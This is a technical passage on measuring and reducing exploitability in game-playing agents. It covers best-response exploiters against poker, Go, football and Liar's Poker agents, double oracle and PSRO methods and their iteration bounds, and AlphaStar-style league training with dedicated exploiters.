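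Lisý and Bowling tested bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the 2016 runners-up, Slumbot and Act1. The bots' designers had computed near-equilibrium policies for simplified games that group similar hands, as in the CFR experiment on limit hold'em, and allow only a few bet sizes. The top three bots of 2016 finished less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand apart, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The table gives LBR's winnings in the same unit.

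| Actions open to LBR | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Bot that does not group hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| 56 bet sizes in all four rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds only | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |
| Pot-sized or all-in bets in the last two rounds only | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |

Each of the three competition bots would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. Most of the losses came from grouping hands. Against Hyperborean, LBR won 4,789 using only bet sizes in the bot's own simplified game, about as much as it won with 56 sizes. These results show that simplified games do hide larger losses in practice.

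The results within each column vary because LBR looks only a short way ahead. Against a player who always calls, a best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything if its hand is more likely than not to win. With 200 big blinds at stake, this earns about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR goes all in as soon as it is the favourite, and earns 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round, it earned 49.

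LBR fails worse in the last column, where the bot distinguishes every hand but has only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all in. When the exploiter is limited to the same four, an exact best response wins 90 from the bot, yet LBR loses 536, which would wrongly suggest that the bot is very hard to exploit. With more bet sizes, LBR wins 2,403, because the bot responds to a bet size outside its set as if it were one of its own.

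### Best-response search with a learned value function

Timbers and colleagues replaced LBR's poker rule with a neural network, so that the method works in many games. At each decision, their exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, runs many simulations. Each simulation starts by drawing a complete position, including the victim's hidden cards, with the exact probabilities that the victim's policy and past actions imply. It then plays forward, using the victim's policy for the victim's moves and, for the exploiter's moves, a search rule that balances promising actions against little-tried ones. When it reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates the result. The exploiter then chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one. Training adjusts the network to predict final results and the search's choices.

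The method needs the victim's action probabilities and a list of possible hidden states short enough to fit in memory. The search can use a learned imitation of the victim instead of the real policy. This weakens the exploiter, but the lower bound on exploitability still holds as long as the final games are against the real victim. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU v4 chips to generate games and four older TPUs to train the network.

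Timbers and colleagues first tested ISMCTS-BR where they knew or could closely estimate what an exact best response earns.

| Victim | Game | Share of the best response's winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | Leduc poker | 98% |
| Random player | Goofspiel (a bidding card game), 4 to 6 cards | 95–97% |
| Random player | Limit hold'em | 90% |
| Random player | Scotland Yard (a pursuit game), four small maps | 96–99% |
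| Random player | Connect 4 and Go | 100% |
| Players who follow one fixed rule, such as "always raise" | Limit hold'em | 89–100% |
| The same | No-limit hold'em with four actions | 77–100% |
| CFR+ stopped after 10 rounds | Goofspiel, 4 to 6 cards | 96–99.9% |
| CFR+ stopped after 10 rounds | Scotland Yard, four small maps | 95–99.9% |

The Go figure assumes that a perfect player always beats a random one, and the 77% is probably too low because it uses an upper estimate of what a best response would earn. These are good results, but most of the victims are very weak and the CFR+ policies come from small games, so the results don't establish that the method gets equally close against a strong agent in a large game.

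The Slumbot result suggests that a large learned exploiter may miss most of a weakness that a short program has already found. The learned exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of the 2016 bot. The short program, LBR, won less than that when it could act freely in every round, but it won 4,020 once its designers used one piece of poker advice and programmed it to wait.

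Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against two Go agents, both trained with the recipe of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. The agents differed in how their value estimates were trained. The exploiter won about 20% of its games against one and 40% against the other. Both figures are below 50%, so neither proves any weakness. The researchers then changed only how they trained the exploiter. It first faced a victim limited to one search simulation per move, then 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800, keeping its network from one stage to the next. Its win rate rose to around 90%.

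Timbers and colleagues had read the first pair of results as a sign that the 20% agent was less exploitable, even though it won only 23% of its games against the other. That conclusion depends on the exploiter having come equally close to a best response against both agents. Each result is only a lower bound on exploitability, so the agent with the smaller bound could still be the more exploitable one. The staged training showed how loose these two bounds were.

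### A small exploiter against Solly

The least demanding general test is to run a standard reinforcement learning algorithm against the frozen victim. This requires only the ability to play games against the victim, not access to its probabilities. The test's main weakness is exploration, because the learner may never try the winning line if it requires a long series of unusual moves. A learner that loses every game also gets little information about which losing moves were better.

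Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used such a test on Solly, an agent for a reduced form of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three private digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns either raising a bid on how many times a digit appears across all hands or challenging the last bid. The final bidder wins 1 unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each of them 1 if it was wrong.

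In the three-player version, one exploiter played against two copies of Solly, with a separate exploiter trained for each seat. Each exploiter was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. The networks had three layers of 64 units and trained for a million steps. The exploiters earned about 1.0 a round, out of a possible 2, against a version of Solly saved after 10,000 training steps, and about 0.25 against later versions.

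The remaining 0.25 is a real weakness. Three copies of Solly are not an equilibrium, because they would average zero over the three seats, and a player who switches to the exploiter's policy gains about 0.25 a round.

No one knows how far the true figure lies above 0.25. The fall from 1.0 shows that Solly became harder for this DQN to beat, but not that its exploitability fell by three quarters. Dewey and colleagues also tried layers four times as wide and found no improvement. This makes it less likely that network size was the obstacle, but the exploiter still trained very little compared with the billions of hands Solly had played, and a different algorithm might have found more. With three players, even a perfect score on this test would guarantee little, because two opponents who do not play like Solly could still make Solly lose.

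### Other checks

Researchers also test agents against held-out opponents, which the agents did not meet in training. These tests can reveal that an agent has learned to beat only its training partners. But held-out opponents usually don't target the agent's particular flaws, as Solly's results in the two-player game illustrate. Solly's opponents included OpenAI's language models GPT-4.1 and o3, and human veterans of the Wall Street trading floors where the game was popular.

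| Opponent | Hands | Solly's winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | +19 | 3 |
| o3 | 1,000 | +9 | 3 |
| Expert humans | 100 | −4 | 10 |
| Trained DQN exploiter | 1,000 | −12 | 3 |

Testing Solly only against the language models would have missed its loss to the exploiter. People can be good exploiters because they can notice a habit within a few games and work out a reply, as the *Street Fighter* players did with low kicks. But they are slow and expensive to test against, so the samples are small. The 95% interval for Solly's result against humans runs from about −24 to +16, which includes both a loss as large as the one to the DQN and a comfortable win.

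Another approach searches for situations in which the agent plays badly. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, which does this for TiZero, a football agent trained for 45 days. Each situation consists of starting positions for the ball and 20 players. MADRID measures how badly TiZero plays in a situation by how much better a reference policy does against TiZero from there than TiZero does against itself. The 51 reference policies are 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple scripted bots. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and keeps the worst situation found so far in each cell. To find new situations, it repeatedly takes a stored one and shifts the players and the ball slightly at random.

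TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies when play started from random positions. When play started from the positions that MADRID found, the reference policies scored against TiZero within 128 steps about 70% of the time. A full match lasts 3,000 steps. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to stop opponents who moved slowly with the ball.

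These failures show what TiZero has not learned, and the search can find them without access to its network. They do not give a lower bound on exploitability in a normal match, because an opponent may be unable to reach those positions from kick-off. Each estimate also averages only four runs, and keeping the highest estimates tends to select ones that are too high by chance, so the stored situations need fresh runs before the exact figures can be relied on.

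### What a credible test reports

*OpenHoldem* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed four common metrics for no-limit poker because papers had used different ones, which made their methods hard to compare. Exploiter results are even harder to compare, because each one depends on the attacker as much as on the victim. Against Slumbot, changing the actions LBR was allowed to take moved the result from 522 to 4,020. A report therefore has to name the exploiter's algorithm and its settings.

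Exploitability results should report the exploiter's training compute alongside the victim's. An exploiter that wins after a thousandth of the victim's training has found a weakness that takes little compute to discover, but a failure after so little training is very weak evidence that the victim is robust. Results should also state what the exploiter can access. Reading the victim's action probabilities makes its task easier than seeing only moves, so failure with that access is stronger evidence of robustness, though success may be harder for an outsider to reproduce.

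Researchers should train several exploiters from different random seeds, because one run may get stuck. A single success proves a weakness, so the best run, retested on fresh games, gives a lower bound on exploitability. The spread of the other runs indicates how reliably the attack works. Researchers should also report whether the exploiter started as a random network, a copy of the victim or an exploiter of a weaker version. In the Go experiments, this choice partly explains why the victims seemed to pass one test and plainly failed another.

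A curve of win rate against training budget is more informative than the final win rate alone. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues trained ISMCTS-BR against a player who always folds and against a policy from seven rounds of CFR+. The two players have almost the same exact exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the training curves show that the CFR+ policy was harder to exploit. If a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, more training would probably find a larger weakness.

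## Building a population from best responses

An exploiter that beats a finished policy can serve as a training opponent. Double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, builds a training method from this idea. The algorithm adds each best response it finds to a population and stops when no new response gains anything. A procedure called the oracle supplies the responses. If the oracle is exact, the algorithm stops at an equilibrium, but if it is a neural network, stopping shows only that training did not find an exploit.

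### Double oracle step by step

Each player starts with a single policy, which can be any policy at all. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Solve the meta-game. This is the table of average results between the two players' stored policies, treated as a game in which each player picks one of them. Its equilibrium gives each player a mixture of stored policies, σ₁ and σ₂.
2. Ask the oracle for a best response to each mixture, chosen from all the policies in the full game.
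3. If neither response gains anything over the current mixtures, stop. Otherwise, store the responses and add their results to the table.

By the definition of equilibrium, no policy in the population gains anything against the mixtures. If the best responses in the full game are already in the population, then no policy in the full game gains anything either, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Every iteration before the last must therefore add at least one new policy. The process must end because a finite game has a finite number of deterministic policies, and at least one best response is always deterministic. Fictitious play differs only in that it responds to a plain average of all past responses.

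In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock alone, double oracle runs as follows:

| Stored policies | Meta-game equilibrium | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Any | 0 |

Adding paper to the population does not change exploitability, and adding scissors reduces it to zero, so exploitability shows no progress before then. The value of the meta-game is even less informative because it is 0 in every row. According to *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), double oracle programs commonly stop when this value changes by less than some threshold. In rock-paper-scissors, that rule would stop training at "always paper", which loses every game to scissors.

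Adding paper does improve the population. A mixture of one third rock and two thirds paper loses only ⅓ a game to a best response (either paper or scissors), and no other mixture of rock and paper does better. Population exploitability is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the stored policies can reach. Here it falls from 1 with rock alone to ⅓ with rock and paper, and to 0 with all three. Double oracle does not find the ⅓ mixture because it solves a meta-game that contains only rock and paper.

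### Learned responses and estimated payoffs

In large games, exact best responses and exact payoff tables are infeasible to compute. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) replaced both with estimates and called the result policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO estimates a best response by training a neural network with reinforcement learning against the opponent's mixture. At the start of each game, it draws one stored policy from the mixture and uses it until the game ends. The stored policies are frozen, so the learner has the same task as an exploiter attacking a victim that has stopped training. PSRO then plays the new policy against the stored ones and enters the average results in the payoff table. These averages contain sampling error, so PSRO computes the meta-game equilibrium from a slightly inaccurate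 table.

PSRO also lets the researcher choose how to weight the stored policies. Equilibrium weights give double oracle, and equal weights give fictitious play. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a simple form of self-play, which in rock-paper-scissors cycles from rock to paper to scissors forever. A drawback of equilibrium weights is that a new response never trains against a policy whose weight is zero, such as rock in the second row of the table. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum probability. In Leduc poker, they got the lowest exploitability when these minimums added up to 40% of the total probability.

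They also compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play, a deep-learning version of fictitious play. In Leduc, PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. The researchers suggest this is because PSRO mixes only whole policies, while neural fictitious self-play learns an average policy that can randomise accurately deep in the game. But PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents.

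### Overfitting to training partners

PSRO was developed partly because independent learners, which train together while treating each other as part of the environment, can become too specialised to their training partners. Lanctot and colleagues called this effect joint-policy correlation. To measure it, they ran the same training several times with different random seeds, then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average combined return of partners from the same run and O is the average for partners from different runs.

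The main test was laser tag, a game on a grid in which each agent sees only part of the map. An agent that hits its opponent twice with a beam earns a point and sends the opponent back to a starting position. The parallel version of PSRO used here trains ten levels of policies at once, each against a mixture of policies from the levels below it. The table gives results for two of the maps.

| Map | Training | Return with own partner | Return with a stranger | Loss |
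|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Independent | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Smaller | Parallel PSRO | 28.2 | 26.6 | 5.5% |
| Larger | Independent | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Larger | Parallel PSRO | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

The PSRO agents scored slightly less with the partners they had trained with and far more with agents they had not trained with. On the larger map, agents trained with five levels lost 15.6% of their score when paired with unfamiliar partners, almost as good a result as with ten levels, while those trained with three levels lost 24.6%. Using only the top-level policy instead of the whole mixture raised the loss to 14.7% on the smaller map but lowered it to 11.8% on the larger one, so the mixture did not always help. In a game of collecting apples, where agents have little need to react to each other, independent learners lost almost nothing with unfamiliar partners.

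Joint-policy correlation shows that good results against a training partner may not carry over to another agent trained in exactly the same way. It does not measure exploitability, because the other agent was not trained to find weaknesses. In this form, the measure also cannot be applied to a zero-sum game, where the two players' returns always add up to zero.

### When the oracle misses an exploit

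With a learned oracle, the stopping test needs an allowance for error. Let β₁ be the learned response to σ₂. Suppose that β₁ earns within ε of a true best response and gains at most δ over the current mixture σ₁. The most that any first player can gain is then

max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, σ₂) − J(σ₁, σ₂)
= [max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, σ₂) − J(β₁, σ₂)] + [J(β₁, σ₂) − J(σ₁, σ₂)]
≤ ε + δ.

The first bracket is the amount by which the learned response falls short of the best response, and the second is the learned response's gain. The same argument applies to the second player, so the exploitability of the mixtures is at most δ + ε. If the learned responses gain at most 0.02 and fall short by at most 0.05, no exploiter can win more than 0.07 a game on average over the two seats.

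Researchers can measure δ as precisely as they like by playing more games. To measure ε, they would need to know what a true best response earns, which is what they trained the network to find out. Reinforcement learning gives no general upper limit on ε for a neural network. The network may stop improving because it is close to a best response, or because it has never tried the winning moves.

Suppose the population contains rock and paper, and the oracle fails to find scissors and returns paper again. Paper gains nothing, so δ = 0 and the algorithm stops. The bound still holds because ε = 1, but it allows an exploitability of 1, which is the exploitability of "always paper". The Go experiments of Timbers and colleagues had the same problem on a large scale, because their exploiter found the victim's weakness only after staged training. A PSRO run that relied on the original training would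 have found no profitable response and stopped.

A negative gain shows that the oracle failed to find a best response. Any stored policy with positive weight in the mixture would gain exactly zero, so a response that gains −0.2 falls at least 0.2 short of the best. A gain of zero could mean either that no exploit exists or that the oracle missed one. Missing an exploit does not damage the population, so researchers can resume training later with a stronger oracle.

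Some experiments avoid the problem by computing exact best responses in small games. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this to compare ways of weighting the population without the random variation of reinforcement learning. Its results are for PSRO with ε = 0, so they do not show how well the same weightings work when a neural network learns the responses.

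### How many iterations double oracle can need

Even with a perfect oracle, double oracle can take far too long. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves this with a game in which both players choose a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one, and equal numbers draw. In the only equilibrium, both players choose n − 1.

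If both populations contain only 0, the best response is 1, which earns 2, whereas any larger number earns only 1. The best responses after that are 2, then 3, and so on. Exploitability stays at 2 until the players reach the top number, when it drops to 0.

The players enter their numbers as k binary digits, one at a time, without seeing each other's digits. Each player has 2ᵏ possible numbers, but the number of states needed to describe the game grows only in proportion to k. With 30 digits, there are about a billion numbers, and double oracle needs more than 350 million iterations on average if each player starts from a random number. The best response and the meta-game equilibrium are unique at every step, so no tie-breaking rule can make double oracle faster.

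Zhang and Sandholm's other examples need different conditions. In the table, "worst case" means that every choice is the one that keeps the algorithm running longest. A game is in tree form if its description has a separate position for every possible history of play, as in the game trees used for poker.

| Game | Policies in the smallest equilibrium, per player | Starting policies | Tie-breaking | Accuracy that takes exponentially many iterations |
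|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, state visible | About 2ᵏ | Any | Any | Almost exact equilibrium only |
| Zero-sum, state hidden (the number game) | 1 | Random | Any | A fixed gap |
| Zero-sum, state visible | 1 | Random | Worst-case best responses | A fixed gap |
| Not zero-sum, tree form, state hidden | 1 | Worst case | Worst-case meta-game equilibria | A gap of order 1/k |
| Zero-sum, tree form, state visible | 2 | Worst case | Worst case for both | A gap below 2/k |

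In the first example, one player tries to guess the other's string of k digits. The equilibrium uses every string, so the population has to contain them all to reach it exactly. But double oracle gets within ε of equilibrium in about 1/ε iterations, so this result is less of a practical concern than the others.

For games in tree form, the known zero-sum example takes exponentially many iterations only if the algorithm makes the worst choice at every tie. Even then, it no longer does so if the algorithm adds a response only when the response improves the payoff by at least some fixed amount, a change that does not affect the number game. The number of positions in the number game's tree would grow roughly as 4ᵏ, so 2ᵏ iterations are not exponential in the size of that tree. The paper leaves open whether a zero-sum game in tree form can force exponentially many iterations without worst-case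 choices.

These are worst cases, and Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle and its deep-learning versions usually need only tens or hundreds of iterations to reach strong play, even in very large games. Two variants, sequence-form double oracle and extensive-form double oracle, have proven limits on iterations that grow only polynomially with the size of the game tree. They can combine actions from different stored policies within one game, so they do not need a separate policy for every combination.

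Another variant, online double oracle, updates the mixture with multiplicative weights while the population is still growing. Its error after T rounds is of order √(k ln k / T), where k is now the size of the larger final population. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) improves this variant by giving a new policy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start, instead of resetting all the weights. This takes little computation, because a policy's average result against all the opponent's past mixtures equals its result against their average. With a suitable discount, the improved method reached substantially lower exploitability in a limited number of rounds in matrix games, poker and Goofspiel.

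### Choosing responses that improve the population

In standard PSRO, each new policy is a response to a mixture calculated from the meta-game alone. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any rule that calculates this mixture, and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N policies in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or does so only after adding every policy, even with an exact oracle. The construction adds policies one at a time, each a best response to the mixture that the rule has just produced, and the last one beats all the others. A different rule could solve the same game in a few steps, but it would need payoffs from outside the population.

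Global PSRO looks for the response that most reduces population exploitability. In Leduc, each round starts with 16 mixtures, one from the usual solver and 15 drawn at random. A single network learns a response to each mixture. The method then estimates the population's exploitability with each response added, by training an exploiter against a mixture that keeps adjusting to the exploiter. It stores the response with the lowest estimate, together with that response's exploiter.

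The table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs. Anytime PSRO, an earlier method, responds to the least exploitable mixture it can find. NeuPL stores the whole population in one network. The version shown uses a weighting rule called AlphaRank and had the lowest final score among the competing methods.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 96.0 million | 153.6 million |
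|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.084 | 0.046 |
| PSRO with equilibrium weights | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.203 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.183 | 0.132 |

After the same number of training steps, Global PSRO was about a quarter as exploitable as standard PSRO. These figures are estimates, and a weak exploiter would make them too low. Adding policies cannot raise true population exploitability, because all the old mixtures are still available, so the rise from 0.056 to 0.084 must be estimation error. The final gap between Global PSRO and the other methods is larger than this rise. In Kuhn poker, a much smaller game, standard PSRO did about as well as Global PSRO or slightly better.

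In the number game, Global PSRO would still raise the population's largest number by at most one with each added policy, because a best response to any mixture of stored numbers is at most one higher than the largest of them.

### Reducing the cost of PSRO

PSRO normally plays separate training games for each player's response. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) instead trains both players' responses on one set of games played with the current mixtures. In Leduc, this cut the number of training games over 100 iterations from 2 million to 1 million. But the simplest version stopped improving at a higher exploitability than standard PSRO, because players following the current mixtures rarely make the moves that an exploit may need.

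The best remedy was to have each player follow its unfinished new response half the time while collecting data. This brought exploitability close to that of standard PSRO, still with half the games. Training separate responses at every tenth iteration closed the remaining gap and brought the total to about 1.1 million games. Bighashdel and colleagues computed exploitability exactly but present it only in graphs. In the poker experiments, they calculated responses from an estimated model of the game instead of training neural networks, so these results do not test how well a deep-learning oracle would perform with the shared data.

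According to their theorem, if players explore at rate η and find responses within ε of the best, the final mixtures are within ε + 2Rη of equilibrium, where R is the range of possible payoffs. At the experiment's rate of η = 0.5, the second term equals R. No player can gain more than R by changing strategy, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. The proof also treats exploration as happening once per game, although players can explore at every decision, so the true error could exceed the bound in long games even at low rates.

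Filling in the payoff table can take longer than training the responses. With 100 policies per player, the newest pair adds 199 matchups, or 199,000 games at 1,000 games each. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) skips these games. It builds a rough table from games already played during training and keeps at most 30 policies, removing a weak one whenever a new one arrives. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long as this method in Leduc, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. In the two-player games, the method also reached lower exploitability than the methods it was compared with, though only slightly lower than the best of them in Leduc. The exploitability results, too, appear only as graphs.

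The comparison scored each population by its equilibrium mixture, which requires an accurate payoff table. Deploying that mixture would require playing the skipped games at the end, about 900,000 for 30 policies per player at 1,000 games per matchup. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a final policy without the table is difficult and may increase exploitability.

Removing policies can also bring back the cycles that a population is meant to prevent. Liu and colleagues claim to prove that PSRO with a limited population still converges if it removes only policies with zero weight in the meta-game equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors with room for two policies is a counterexample. If the population is rock and paper, the equilibrium is paper, so the best response, scissors, replaces rock, which has zero weight. The equilibrium is then scissors, so rock replaces paper. Paper then replaces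 scissors, which restarts the cycle. The proof measures progress by the sum of the players' payoffs, but that sum is always zero in a zero-sum game, so it can't show progress there. In the Leduc experiments, a limit of 30 policies worked much better than a limit of 5.

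## League training with dedicated exploiters

PSRO trains one policy against a frozen population, stores it and starts on the next. League training instead keeps a group of agents learning at the same time, and some of them train only to beat the others. DeepMind developed the method for AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the real-time strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, and several measurements suggested that it became harder to exploit as it trained. But its designers did not report training new exploiters against the finished agents. Li and colleagues ran that test on their own league agents in *Street Fighter II*, and the agents lost about 94% of games to the new exploiters.

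### The agents in AlphaStar's league

*StarCraft II* players gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. They see only the parts of the map near their own units. A game lasts about ten minutes and requires thousands of decisions. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units. Strategies counter each other as in rock-paper-scissors, so self-play can cycle through the same strategies.

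In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a league of twelve learning agents. All start from networks trained on 971,000 recorded games to imitate human players. From time to time, the system adds a frozen copy of a learning agent to the league as a future opponent. It also resets some agents to the imitation network.

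| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | Current main agents (35%), all stored players (50%), stored main agents and main exploiters that they fail to beat (15%) | Current main agents or older copies of them | All stored players |
| New copy stored | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
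| Reset | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with 25% probability |

Main exploiters search for weaknesses in the current main agents. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against them plays some matches against older copies of the main agents, because an agent that almost always loses learns little. League exploiters search for strategies that no stored player can beat. Both kinds of exploiter can be easy to beat. Resetting them encourages them to find new strategies, while their stored copies keep the old exploits in the main agents' training. DeepMind's own summary, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to beat everyone else.

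Each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours. The league trained for 44 days, using 32 Google TPU v3 chips per agent, and produced almost 900 players.

### How the league chooses opponents

Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight. In a large league, this wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats. AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to past results. If the learning agent beats an opponent with probability x, that opponent gets a weight of (1 − x)^p. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents.

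Games against much stronger opponents can also be a waste, so main exploiters and struggling main agents use the weight x(1 − x), which favours even matches. The table shows how each rule divides games among three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time.

| Weight | Beaten 90% of the time | Beaten 50% | Beaten 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 − x | 7% | 33% | 60% |
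| (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) matters most when an exploit is rare. Suppose an agent beats 99 stored players 95% of the time and one exploiter 10% of the time. With equal weights, it meets the exploiter in 1% of games, and fixing the weakness would raise its 94% average win rate by less than one percentage point. If each player is instead weighted by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against that player, the agent meets the exploiter in 77% of games.

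Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss agents, no exploiters and 10 billion training steps. They measured each agent's Elo against a fixed set of test agents and its win rate against the past version of itself that it beat least often, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Win rate against hardest past version |
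|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP | 1273 | About 70% |
| Equal weights | 1143 | About 70% |

Self-play alone gave almost the highest rating, but the agent lost more often than it won against one of its own past versions. Mixing the two methods kept the high rating and prevented most of this forgetting.

### What the exploiters added

In the same setting, Vinyals and colleagues added the two kinds of exploiter one at a time.

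| League | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

On the paper's rating scale, which differs slightly from standard Elo, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 76% of games.

Relative population performance is one league's expected win rate against another when each league plays its equilibrium mixture of players. Suppose the first league contains paper and scissors and the second contains rock and paper. The first league's best mixture plays paper two thirds of the time and wins 67% against either opponent, counting draws as half a win. A league scores well if it can exploit the other league without being easily exploited by it. The score depends on the opposing league, so 62% does not measure robustness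 on its own.

The score also covers the whole league, including its exploiters, so adding strong exploiters can raise it even if the main agents stay just as exploitable. The Elo figures cover only the main agents, but they measure average strength against a fixed set of opponents. The experiment shows that exploiters made the main agents stronger and the league harder to counter, but it did not measure how often a new exploiter could beat a main agent.

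### Signs that AlphaStar became more robust

Vinyals and colleagues give several reasons to think the full league made its main agents more robust. The main exploiters became less successful over time. The main agents also improved against 17 held-out opponents, each trained without exploiters to follow a particular strategy, such as building flying units early. The equilibrium mixture of all league players put little weight on old ones, which suggests that training was not cycling through the same strategies.

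Cycles were also much rarer among the main agents. The researchers counted sets of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. There were more possible sets with an exploiter, but not nearly enough to explain this roughly 15,000-fold difference.

The decline of the main exploiters is ambiguous because each had less than a day to catch up with agents that had trained for weeks, and may have failed for lack of time. Huang, Wu and colleagues saw the same decline when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, and treated it as a defect of the exploiters. The other evidence comes from opponents that did not train against the final agents.

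Vinyals and colleagues state that AlphaStar's online matches against people did not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it over many games. Huang and colleagues found published games in which strong players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with defensive cannons built near the opponent's base. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

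### Why the league has no convergence theorem

The convergence theorem for fictitious play requires each new policy to be a best response to the average of past policies, and double oracle needs exact best responses to a meta-game equilibrium. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) trains agents against neither the average nor the equilibrium, and in a small example it can push an agent away from equilibrium.

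Suppose a rock-paper-scissors league stores four players, two that always play rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors. The main agent has reached the equilibrium and plays each action a third of the time. Counting a draw as half a win, it wins half its games against each stored player, so PFSP gives all four the same weight. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, always playing paper against this mix would earn ½ − ¼ = ¼ a game. Training therefore pushes the agent towards paper, which scissors beats every time. Adding self-play does not prevent this, because every action earns 0 on average against a copy that plays uniformly. The weights change as the agent changes and may push it back towards equilibrium, but PFSP does not guarantee this.

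Fictitious play also moves away from equilibrium from one round to the next, but its convergence theorem is about the average policy. AlphaStar deploys its latest networks instead of an average, so the theorem would not apply to them even if the league used equal weights.

AlphaStar's exploiters are far from exact best responses. They stop training when they reach a 70% win rate or run out of time, and a neural network may miss an exploit even with more time. AlphaStar also penalises all agents, including exploiters, for departing from a network trained to imitate human players. The penalty helps them find sensible strategies, which random exploration almost never does in this game, but it discourages exploits that humans would not use. Some simpler methods of training against an exploiter have convergence proofs, but these proofs do not extend to AlphaStar's league.

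### Leagues with less computing power

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) built a league that processed training data about 50 times more slowly than AlphaStar's. It played only Zerg against Zerg on one map. When they copied AlphaStar's three agent roles, nearly all the agents were using the same few units after five days. Training each exploiter for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days between resets. With fewer steps, exploiters that restarted from the imitation network could not catch up with the main agent.

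Han and colleagues dropped the league exploiters and added three new kinds of exploiter, which differ in where they start:

- Specific exploiters start from one of six imitation networks, each specialised in a particular unit or strategy.
- Evolutionary exploiters start from the past exploiter with the best record against the main agent.
- Adaptive evolutionary exploiters start from a past exploiter that wins between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent.

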